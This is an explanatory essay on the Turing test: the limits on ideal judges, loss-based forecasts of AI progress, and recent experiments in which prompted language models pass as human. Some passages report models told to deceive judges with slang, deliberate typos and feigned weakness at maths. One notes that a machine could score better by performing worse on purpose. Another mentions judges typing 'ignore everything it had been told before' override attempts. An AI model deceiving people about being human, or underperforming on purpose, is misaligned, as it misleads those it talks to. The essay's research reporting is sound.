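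Accuracy in a three-party game also has an upper limit. It equals a standard score for detectors, the chance that a detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a survey of detection methods, reports a theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues that this chance cannot exceed ½ + TV − ½TV², which is 68% in the example.

A judge who ignores the conversation and tosses a coin will pick the human half the time. An ideal judge can't do worse than that, so no machine can win more than 50% of three-party games against one. It can reach 50% only by giving every answer exactly as often as a human would. A higher win rate, such as GPT-4.5's 73%, must come from the judges' errors. Reversing those judges' verdicts would have picked the human 73% of the time, so the conversations did contain usable differences, which the judges misinterpreted.

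*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) treats any result above 50% as a sign that the experimenters made a mistake, and applies this to GPT-4's 54% in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment. But that was a two-party test, where the 50% limit applies to the judges' accuracy, not to the share of machines they call human. The judges were right about 46% of the machines and 67% of the people, an average of 56.5%, so GPT-4 did not push their accuracy below 50%. Even in a three-party test, a careful experimenter would find that the machine wins well over 50% of the time if ordinary judges have the wrong idea of what people sound like.

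### How evidence builds up

A longer conversation gives the judge more to go on, and one can calculate how much more. The judge starts at even odds. After each *token* (the unit in which language models handle text, a word or part of one), the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities of that token, given everything said before it. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios, and the average logarithm of the ratio is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

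D = Σ H(x) ln(H(x)/M(x))

The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm. This version of the formula applies when the contestant is human. When the contestant is the machine, H and M swap places, and the result can differ somewhat. In the arithmetic example, a human's reply provides 0.092 nats on average, counting the many humans who get the sum right and so shift the odds slightly towards the wrong verdict. Odds of 99 to 1 require ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so the judge would need about 50 independent questions of this kind.

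Suppose a machine imitates people well enough to differ from them by only 0.01 nats per token. The judge's odds then grow by about 1% per token and reach 99 to 1 after about 460 tokens, or about 350 words. A judge who extracts only a tenth of the available evidence needs about 4,600 tokens. Both conversations would be much longer than those in the experiments that language models have passed. According to Rahimov and colleagues, the median game in Jones and Bergen's 2025 study had about eight messages, roughly four from each side. If a contestant's four messages came to 60 tokens, they would provide 0.6 nats, and the judge's odds would typically be less than 2 to 1 even with perfect use of the evidence.

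KL divergence also limits how accurate a judge can be in a short test. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses Pinsker's inequality, which caps the total variation distance at the square root of half the KL divergence. An ideal judge in a two-party test needs a distance of 0.4 to reach the 70% accuracy in Turing's forecast, and that requires a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, no judge could reach 70% in fewer than 32 tokens.

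The full title of that paper calls perfect detection mathematically impossible, which is true wherever human and machine can produce the same text. But Chakraborty and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that however slightly two sources differ, the total variation distance between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so a perfect judge's error approaches zero. The messages in a conversation are not independent samples, and Schnell cautions that although extra text can never make the best possible judge less accurate, it need not push the error towards zero. For example, if a machine differs from people only in how it says hello, the text after its greeting doesn't help the judge.

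If a machine's output keeps differing from a human's, an ideal judge will detect the difference in a long enough test. It is therefore more useful to ask how many tokens the judge needs to identify the machine than whether the machine passes.

### From fooling the judge to forecasting human-level AI

That number is closely related to the one that engineers minimise when they train a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token of human text, and its *loss* measures how little probability it gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. The loss is the sum of the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove, and the KL divergence between human text and the model's predictions. Any reduction in loss therefore reduces the KL divergence, which slows the rate at which an ideal judge gathers evidence.

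Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a group that studies trends in AI, used this connection to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. Their "Direct Approach", described in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". If an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as good, because the judge could use any defect to tell them apart. They do not assume the converse. A program can be superb at Go and play quite unlike a person, so the method gives only an upper bound on the computing power required.

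Barnett and Besiroglu start with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to a large set of language models in 2022. The law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. They treat the law's constant term as the unpredictability of human writing and the rest of the predicted loss as KL divergence. They then use the divergence to calculate how many tokens an ideal judge would need to identify the model.

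Human judges are slower than a perfect judge, so this number is multiplied by a *human slowdown factor*. The factor is assumed to be constant, and the mathematics comes out the same if people reason perfectly but notice only a fixed fraction of the clues. The last step is to choose how long the model must escape detection. In the chess example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell the model's play from a grandmaster's. Hardly any game lasts that long, so the model is probably about as good as a grandmaster, or better.

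Epoch AI's interactive version, published in 2023, uses scientific writing as the task for human-level AI in general. It bases the required length on a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, but allows a range from 2,000 to 222,000. The slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a human expert needs than an ideal judge, has a median of 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. At 53, a human expert would need about 24,000 tokens, or more than four papers, to detect the model that an ideal judge detects after 460. With projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms added, the default settings gave a median date of 2029 for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI warned that these were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

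That range is wide partly because two of the numbers, the slowdown factor and the required length, came from a poll of Epoch's staff. With the scaling law's exponents, the divergence shrinks only as the 0.15 power of computation, so a model needs about three million times as much computation to last ten times as many tokens. The slowdown factor's range of 10 to 290 changes the answer by nine or ten orders of magnitude. To narrow the range, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop once they were 90% sure of its source. According to Epoch AI's page, there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can do this.

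A second difficulty is estimating the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove. The method depends on the gap between a model's loss and the floor, which is so small that a slight error in the floor changes the result greatly. If a model's loss is 0.76 nats per token, an ideal judge needs 460 tokens when the floor is 0.75 but only 77 when it is 0.70. Early critics noted that the constant in a scaling law is the loss that one type of model would approach on one collection of text, which need not equal the true unpredictability of human writing. Barnett agreed, though he thought the two should be close for a flexible enough model. The choice of text also matters, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to internet text, and predicting web pages better doesn't guarantee predicting scientific writing better.

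If a model's text is indistinguishable from human text, we can infer that the model is as competent as humans only in the abilities that the text displays. A physics paper records the result of an experiment but omits the weeks spent finding out why the apparatus leaked. KL divergence is also an average over tokens, so it reflects how often and how improbably a model departs from human text, but not how much each departure matters. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in ten thousand tokens, and the mistake gives an ideal judge 5 nats of evidence, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. A slight but constant oddity in punctuation could easily raise it more.

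Epoch AI switched off the interactive version when it rebuilt its website in March 2024, but the idea behind it has become important again. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies agree on limits to development based partly on perplexity, another way of expressing loss. His evidence is that OpenAI's models gained major new abilities as their loss fell, from fluent conversation at about 0.99 to groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He concedes that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases ability without lowering the loss.

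That second concession matters most for the Turing test. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for, among other things, solving problems correctly. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

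The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stages of training.

These results don't refute the Direct Approach, which allowed from the start that developers might find a more efficient route to ability than copying people, but they do suggest that developers found one. Over those years OpenAI's models became much better at solving problems while their underlying knowledge of how people write barely improved, so a test of imitation would not have detected most of the change.

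### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, Ned Block attacked the principle that indistinguishability implies competence. He imagined a team listing every sensible conversation that could fit within the length of the test. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the current one so far and types its next line. Its answers would be as good as the team's, and if the team chose them with the same frequencies as humans would, even an ideal judge could do no better than guess. Yet the machine only looks things up, and Block thought that any intelligence it displayed belonged to the people who wrote the list. Tim Maudlin's look-up table derives from this machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often present Block's machine as a knockdown objection to the Turing test.

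The computer scientists Stuart Shieber, in 2007, and Scott Aaronson, in 2011, replied that nobody could store the list. An English word carries very roughly ten bits of information, equivalent to a free choice among about a thousand words. If the judge types sixty words during the test, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, and the list needs a reply for each. The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. At five bits per word, the judge would reach the same number of inputs with 120 words, which is still a short conversation. The machine that Turing forecast, with storage for 10⁹ binary digits, could not hold even a one-bit reply to every three-word question at ten bits per word.

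Any machine that can actually be built and that answers well wherever the judge takes the conversation must compute its replies from something vastly smaller than a list of them. Shieber makes this an explicit premise, arguing that passing is good evidence of intelligence provided that the machine's storage does not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

The storage reply works for the Turing test as a benchmark, which is applied to machines that exist, but not as a definition of intelligence. It rules out only one way of passing without intelligence, because a program can be far smaller than Block's table and still be shallow, as ELIZA was. It also depends on a judge who might ask anything, since a program with a modest stock of prepared answers can do well against one who asks about the weather and the weekend.

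### What the ideal judge has to know

False passes become rare when the judge can ask anything. If a machine reasons worse than people do, some question will reveal this, and the ideal judge will ask it. This answers much of the worry that a machine could pass on charm, at least in a long test, but it makes the opposite error, failing a capable machine, more likely.

The arithmetic example shows why, because the ideal judge there treated a *correct* answer as the sign of a machine. Suppose engineers improve the machine until it gets the sum right 90% of the time and divides the rest equally between wrong totals and refusals. The machine is now better at sums but easier to detect: the total variation distance rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the judge's accuracy from 60% to 70%. To do as well as possible in the test, the machine would have to get worse until it was right exactly half the time. An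 ideal judge also uses differences that have nothing to do with ability. Barnett and Besiroglu remark that a single pixel could in theory give such a judge strong evidence that a model had made a picture, and frequent semicolons would do the same in conversation. The ideal judge also already knows how people rate dry leaves as hiding places, which French needed a poll to learn.

The judge must also know which people's writing to use as the standard. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a child sitting an exam write differently. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as machine-made. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The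 detectors relied partly on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. Another group built detectors specifically for one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results and no such bias. An ideal judge for one population could therefore be a poor judge for another.

A judge testing only whether a contestant can add needs to know just the correct total, which is the same no matter who is being tested. To identify the human contestant, the ideal judge must also know how often people forget to carry a digit.

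## Experiments in which machines try to pass as human

Real judges don't know how often people forget to carry a digit, and the programs that did best in early imitation games exploited such gaps in judges' knowledge. ELIZA answered with questions, as a psychotherapist might, so its lack of knowledge about the world didn't seem strange.

Programs entered for the Loebner Prize used similar tricks. The 1991 winner succeeded partly by imitating human typing errors. The contest ran from 1991 to 2019, with games lasting 5 to 25 minutes, and each year the most humanlike program earned a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The contest also offered a silver medal and $25,000 to any program that fooled half the judges in a typed three-party test, and a gold medal and $100,000 to one that passed a harder test in a robot body. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports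 that no program won the silver or gold medal.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, fooled 29% of the judges at a 2012 contest, two years before the event that made it famous. Like ELIZA, it did well by giving judges a reason to expect less of the person they were talking to.

Language models made such excuses less necessary. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game called Human or Not?, in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a machine. Players who talked to a language model recognised it only 60% of the time. But each player was both judge and contestant, and Temtsin and colleagues note that some imitated chatbots to mislead their partners. The game also had no weak machine for comparison, so nobody could tell how hard the players were trying.

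### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen have made the most thorough attempt to settle the matter, and several of the figures above come from their 2025 preprint. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and includes an additional experiment.

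The players in the original games were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who played for course credit, and 158 paid workers from Prolific, a website that supplies participants for research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human contestant. The judge typed to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, in messages of at most 300 characters. After five minutes, or sooner if they liked, judges picked the human, said how sure they were and gave a reason. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not give it away. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes.

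Four systems took part: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. In a basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. They also supplied the rules, recent news and facts the human players would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played some games with this prompt alone and others with a persona prompt, which also told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models in a preliminary study, so the results are roughly the best they could get.

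| Contestant | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, both models passed in both groups, since their win rates were not significantly below 50%. With the basic prompt, they failed among the undergraduates but passed among the Prolific workers. The Prolific result is weak because GPT-4.5 won only 32 of its 76 games there, and a contestant with an even chance of winning each game would do that badly about one time in ten. GPT-4.5's true win rate could easily be below 50%, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

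The undergraduates correctly identified each machine more often than the Prolific workers did. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus. Still, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

Jones and Bergen also ran a version in which every game lasted fifteen minutes instead of five, to give judges more time to question the two strangers. They recruited 205 people from Prolific, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Among Prolific workers in the shorter games, LLaMa had won 65% and ELIZA 27%, so the extra time may have helped judges somewhat, though each drop is small enough to be due to chance. The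 experiment included no language model with the basic prompt, so it can't show whether the persona matters as much over fifteen minutes.

### What the judges asked

Turing imagined judges who would ask for sonnets and set chess problems, but in 61% of the five-minute games the judge made small talk, asking about the contestant's day or job. In 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning, even counting questions about the news. The most common reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned style of language (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many judges gave no reason beyond a feeling that they could tell.

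Judges may have had good reason to avoid hard questions. Computers now do arithmetic and logic better than people, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people have therefore come to see social intelligence as the hardest thing for machines to imitate. Verdicts were among the most accurate when judges cited a contestant's ignorance, as when one remarked that a contestant "didn't know something that any AI should know". An ideal judge would apply the same rule to Turing's addition problem and count a correct answer against the contestant.

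The judges who did best were the few who typed gibberish or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by ordering it to ignore everything it had been told before. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, though French had expected questions about such experiences to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training text contains many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In their two-party experiment a year earlier, in 2024, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths 78%. The two experiments used different formats and models, and skilful judges may prefer certain questions, so this is only weak evidence that the most effective questions have changed.

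These habits weaken Dennett's defence of the test, which relied on a judge who can ask anything. The San Diego judges could do so but mostly made small talk, which can let even a simple program pass as human. Some judges chose ELIZA over a real person because it was sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA's script had not changed since the 1960s, but people had come to expect machines to be polite, so its faults now looked human.

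### The same model with and without a persona

Comparing the two prompts tests the objection that the Turing test rewards knowing what people expect. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability under both. Only the instructions about how to seem human differed, and they raised its win rate from 36% to 73%. LLaMa's rose from 38% to 56%. If the win rate measured general problem-solving ability, it should hardly have changed.

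The results with the basic prompt look like the false failures that the objection predicts. GPT-4o could write working software and answer questions on almost any subject, yet it won about as often as ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 won somewhat more often, but its win rate was not significantly higher than ELIZA's in either group.

An earlier experiment, reported in Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), varied the instructions more widely. On a public website, 1,979 people played a two-party test, and Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730 games. (Jones gave Communications of the ACM figures from an earlier count.) Interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 6% to 50% of games, depending on its prompt. In the most successful prompt, code-named Dragon, Jones and Bergen instructed it to be young, blunt and a little silly, to type mostly in lower case, to misspell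 words, to admit ignorance and to be "pretty bad at math". Interrogators judged real people human in 66% of games and ELIZA in 22%.

Changing a single feature of a prompt also affected the success rate. Asking for some spelling and grammar mistakes instead of a few raised it from 35% to 50%. With another prompt, asking for many instead of some raised it from 12% to 39%, although GPT-4 played only 16 games in the version that scored 12%. Typing errors were thus still helping contestants three decades after the first Loebner Prize. By contrast, a model would lose marks on an exam for following an instruction to be bad at maths and make mistakes.

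Commenting on the later persona results in UC San Diego's article *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen grants that the models can appear humanlike but says they have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". The basic prompt stated the goal, and the models had been trained on more human conversation than anyone alive has read, but they did not work out the manner that would have won. Jones and Bergen, who knew what judges expect, had to supply it. In the terms of the objection, part of the knowledge of human preferences that GPT-4.5 used to win came from them.

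### Whether the prompt adds an ability or draws one out

On a competing interpretation, the model had already learnt slang, timing and humour from its training text, since a few sentences of instructions cannot teach them, and the persona only selected one of the many styles it could adopt. Companies train their models to answer as helpful assistants, whose tidy paragraphs make them easier to recognise as machines. The low score with the basic prompt would then reflect this default style, which the persona would replace.

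Jones and Bergen lean towards this view. They argue that every program needs some instructions, including ELIZA, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into the model instead of prompting for it, and they see no reason why that should change the verdict. They concede that the poor results with the basic prompt matter, because they suggest that even very able models could not easily infer what would seem human.

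If the prompt did all the work, it would help every model equally. In the 2023 experiment it did not:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | 5% | 17% |
| Juliet | 14% | 24% |
| November | 20% | 31% |
| Dragon | 14% | 50% |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with each prompt, so the choice of model mattered a good deal. The table can't show which of GPT-4's abilities made the difference, because it was better both at reasoning and at following an elaborate character description. The table also has little data on GPT-3.5, which played only 28 games with the Dragon prompt because the site's software favoured contestants that were winning. A year later, using an adapted version of the same prompt, GPT-3.5 seemed human to paid participants in 50% of conversations and GPT-4 in 54%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was much the better reasoner, but the Turing test didn't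 distinguish the two in that experiment.

The best evidence for the rival reading comes from an experiment in Finland in which a model wrote its own instructions. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used the result almost unchanged, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the human contestant's. ChatGPT wrote that the aim was to seem like an ordinary person, not an intelligent or helpful one. Its prompt called for incomplete sentences, hesitation, forgotten details and evasive answers, and ruled out lists, textbook structure and constant friendly agreement. The researchers gave ChatGPT no advice on what seems human, yet it reached much the same strategy as Jones and Bergen.

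Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail because much less Finnish than English is available for training and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed the experiment, each acting as judge in one game and human contestant in another. They could ask anything, had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were too unsure to count either way. The sample is too small to rule out that judges would be right 60% of the time in a larger one, and matching the length of the model's answers to the human's removed a clue. Still, the result doesn't suggest that the judges did better than chance.

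Bergen's remark was therefore fair about the models he tested, but a later model could work out how to seem human when asked to. This shows more ability than the persona results did, since devising a strategy from only a statement of the goal is a kind of problem-solving. But the win rate is still no better a measure of general problem-solving, because the problem ChatGPT solved was about what people expect, and the alien engineer would still lose. Even if a prompt only draws out an ability that a model already has, the score depends on whether anyone has drawn it out, so a low win rate may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

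### Winning more often than chance

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its three-party games, while an ideal judge would never let a machine win more than half. This result differs in kind from a 50% win rate because it means that the judges noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans but misread it. They misread it so consistently that reversing all their verdicts would have identified GPT-4.5 as the machine in 73% of its games, almost as often as they correctly identified ELIZA (77%).

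Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, in one sense, winning too often might count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They explain that a machine can match the judge's idea of a person, and avoid the judge's idea of an AI, better than a real person does. They add that if two humans played against each other, one might win most of the time because of a livelier manner, and nobody would call the winner inhuman. On this view, GPT-4.5 seems more humanlike than most people in the way that someone may write better poetry than most people.

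The comparison with poetry is of limited help, because a better poet has more of what poetry readers want. By analogy, a contestant who wins 73% of the time has more of what judges want in a person, which is what the objection says the test rewards. Jones and Bergen remark that people might have matched the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

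The Finnish judges often misread colloquial language as a sign of a person. After each answer they recorded which contestant they took for human, and why. Sixteen of them cited colloquial language, in 23 assessments altogether, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. The machine was usually the one writing colloquially. Judges did somewhat better when they went by memories, feelings and tastes, and better still when they looked for known quirks of language models, although that last group contained only 24 assessments. On the 2023 website, too, judges often cited an informal tone as a reason for thinking an AI was human, but rarely did so for actual humans.

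These findings count against one of Jones and Bergen's arguments. They hold that a model may fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But if judges rely on a superficial sign, the contestant who shows the most of it will win, and a machine instructed to use slang may well show more of it than a person who is just chatting. In the argument's favor, the human contestants were also trying to convince the judge and could have used the same trick, though most evidently did not know it would work.

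Turing's standard for the machine was how often a man could pass for a woman, but hardly anyone measured this for 75 years. Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, ran 37 games between a man and a woman, and judges identified the two correctly in only 16. The men won 57% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from 50% but shows that a human impostor can also do as well as the real thing. GPT-5's 59% in the fifteen-minute games is close to the men's result, though the two experiments are too different for the comparison to tell us much.

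### An experiment that fooled one judge in 37

The same team ran 37 games with a machine in the man's place, and the judges were right in 36. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of machines passing the Turing test are premature. They believe their experiment followed Turing's instructions more closely than any other, and it was a careful one. Each person played one game in one role. Judges sat in a separate room from the contestants, practised on a dummy chatbot first, and gave their verdicts by sticking notes marked "COMPUTER" and "HUMAN" on two laptops. They could take as long as they wished. Nobody from the computer science or philosophy departments took part, since Turing had said in 1952 that judges should not be experts on machines.

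| | Jones and Bergen, five minutes | Jones and Bergen, fifteen minutes | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Prescribed manner | Introverted young person, slang | The same | Student, formal language, frequent grammatical errors |
| Time | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit; 14 minutes on average |
| Players | Students and paid online workers, eight rounds each | Paid online workers, four rounds each | University members, one game each, under supervision |
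| Judges who picked the human | 27% | 41% | 97% |

Temtsin and colleagues attribute the earlier passes mainly to short games. Time pressure may lead judges to ask simpler questions, and a machine that gives long answers can use up the clock. Their own data offer little support for this. Only four of their 74 games, counting both kinds, ended within five minutes, and the judges were right in all four. Game length did not predict whether the verdict was correct, but only one judge in the machine games was mistaken, too few errors to test the relationship well. Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games lasted about as long as the average game in New Zealand, and two models still passed. The Finnish games had no time limit.

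The prompt is a likelier cause. The New Zealand team told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at their university, write formally in at most two sentences, make frequent grammatical errors, and seldom ask a question in return. Formal sentences full of mistakes are an odd combination, and they lack the informality that judges elsewhere took as a sign of a person. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself. If nothing else slowed the replies, their speed alone could have exposed the machine.

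GPT-4-Turbo was also a weaker model than GPT-4.5. It dates from 2023, and the team chose it over the original GPT-4 because it was cheaper. The fairest comparison in San Diego is therefore with GPT-4o, also from the GPT-4 family, which played without a persona. The undergraduates there picked the human over GPT-4o in 45 of 54 games, or 83%. The 97% figure is not much higher, and differences in supervision, practice and time may account for the gap. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría found much the same in a smaller experiment, where judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games.

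Neither team tried the other's prompt, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown. But Rahimov and colleagues held the model and prompt fixed and changed the conditions. They used a very small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the test. In the simple version, a judge chatted with it for two minutes in a single window. In the strict version, the judge first passed a quiz on the instructions, then talked to the model and a person side by side for five minutes. Both the judge and the human contestant earned a bonus if the judge was right. With a humanlike persona, judges were right 44% of the time in the simple version and 71% in the strict one. Without the persona, they were right 68% and 93% of the time.

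Better conditions thus helped the judges by about 25 points, and the persona helped the machine by about as much. Each group had only 29 to 41 games, and the strict version changed the format, time and incentives at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The results do suggest that a weak model with no persona will almost always lose when attentive judges can compare it with a person, which is roughly the situation in which GPT-4-Turbo lost.

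Temtsin and colleagues have less support for their suggestion that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental. By the time they published, in August 2026, GPT-5 had won 59% of its fifteen-minute games and ChatGPT 5.2 had passed in Finnish. Their results are good evidence that an older model with an unsuitable prompt will not fool a patient judge, but the newer results show that other models can.

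### Groups, voices and particular people

Other experiments in 2026 changed what the machine has to imitate. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which every participant was both judge and contestant. The paper reports that the models sometimes passed as human and that people made several unexpected mistakes, but that traces of human authorship remained detectable.

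Spoken conversation seems to be harder for machines. In tests described in *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners recognised conversations between a person and a machine as such 84% of the time. Turing excluded voices from his game, and a machine that is easy to recognise by its voice may still be able to think.

The most demanding variant asks a machine to pass for one particular individual. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, call this the Personal Imitation Game. They built a system to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that author's private messages, and recruited 20 of the author's friends and colleagues as judges. In 10 rounds the judge chose between the system and a friend who was also impersonating the author, and picked the system in 7. In 20 rounds the real author took part, and the judge picked the author in 13.

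With so few rounds, both results are compatible with guessing. If they hold up, they fit the explanation that GPT-4.5 beat real people because judges have only a general idea of how strangers talk, and a machine can match that idea better than an actual stranger does. A judge who knows the person has a much more accurate idea of how they talk, and the machine's win rate against the genuine contestant was 35%.

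It might have been even lower under Turing's rules, which let the judge ask anything. Wellyanto and colleagues gave the players set topics, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In their earlier games among people, they disqualified anyone who strayed into unrelated personal questions, because questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game trivial.

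## Who should judge: ordinary people, experts or machines

The same machine can do well with one group of judges and badly with another, so anyone running a Turing test has to decide who should judge. In the San Diego study, LLaMa with a persona prompt won more often when the judges were Prolific workers than when they were undergraduates. Turing asked for ordinary people, while others have proposed experts, people with a record of identifying machines, or a machine trained to judge. The choice affects what a contestant has to know to win, so it bears on the objection that winning depends on knowing what people expect.

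### The average judge

Turing wrote in 1950 of an "average" judge, and two years later he said that judges should not be expert about machines. The organisers of the first Loebner contest, in 1991, followed his advice and chose ten judges with no special knowledge of computer science. They found them through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond the ability to type.

Gonçalves suggests two reasons for Turing's preference for non-expert judges. The first is that Turing expected experts to be biased against machines. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing observed that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He thought we are unlikely to see intelligence in behaviour that we can explain and predict, so two people may disagree about the same machine because only one of them has worked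 out its rules. Gonçalves connects this with the *AI effect*, the tendency to assume that a task takes intelligence until a machine succeeds at it.

This is a good reason not to let experts grade a machine they have already identified, but a weaker reason to keep them out of the Turing test, where a judge doesn't know which contestant is the machine and so can't yet explain away its answers. In the three-party test, even a suspicious expert has to pick one contestant as the human. Experts are also harder to fool because they know the signs that reveal a machine.

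The second reason is that a machine passing with ordinary people as judges would mark a change in how the public sees machines. Gonçalves cites Turing's belief that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and adds that experts might be too close to the subject to notice the change. Turing did hold that belief, but he presented it as a separate prediction and never as his reason for choosing average judges. It would also be an odd reason for him to have, because a test that records a shift in public opinion is something like the Gallup poll he had dismissed as absurd.

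Ordinary judges are prone to the *ELIZA effect*, the readiness to imagine a mind behind quite simple behaviour. Turing had noticed it by 1948, long before it had a name, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". Joseph Weizenbaum set out to produce the effect. In 1962 he published the article *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, with the stress on "appear", and his program ELIZA followed four years later.

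In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) interprets Turing's "average" judge as a mathematical abstraction from the verdicts of many judges, rather than a type of person. On this reading, the test always needs many judges. Kabbach traces the idea to Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian astronomer who turned to statistics. Astronomers knew that single measurements of a star contain errors and that the mean of many is closer to the truth, and Quetelet applied the same method to people. The reading fits Turing's forecast well, since a 70% chance of a correct identification means little for one judge in one game.

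But averaging removes only the errors that vary from judge to judge. Suppose every judge has the same wrong idea of how people talk, and so has only a 27% chance of picking the human over GPT-4.5, the rate in the 2025 experiment. If eleven such judges voted independently on the same two contestants, the majority would pick the human about one time in twenty, and a larger jury would do worse.

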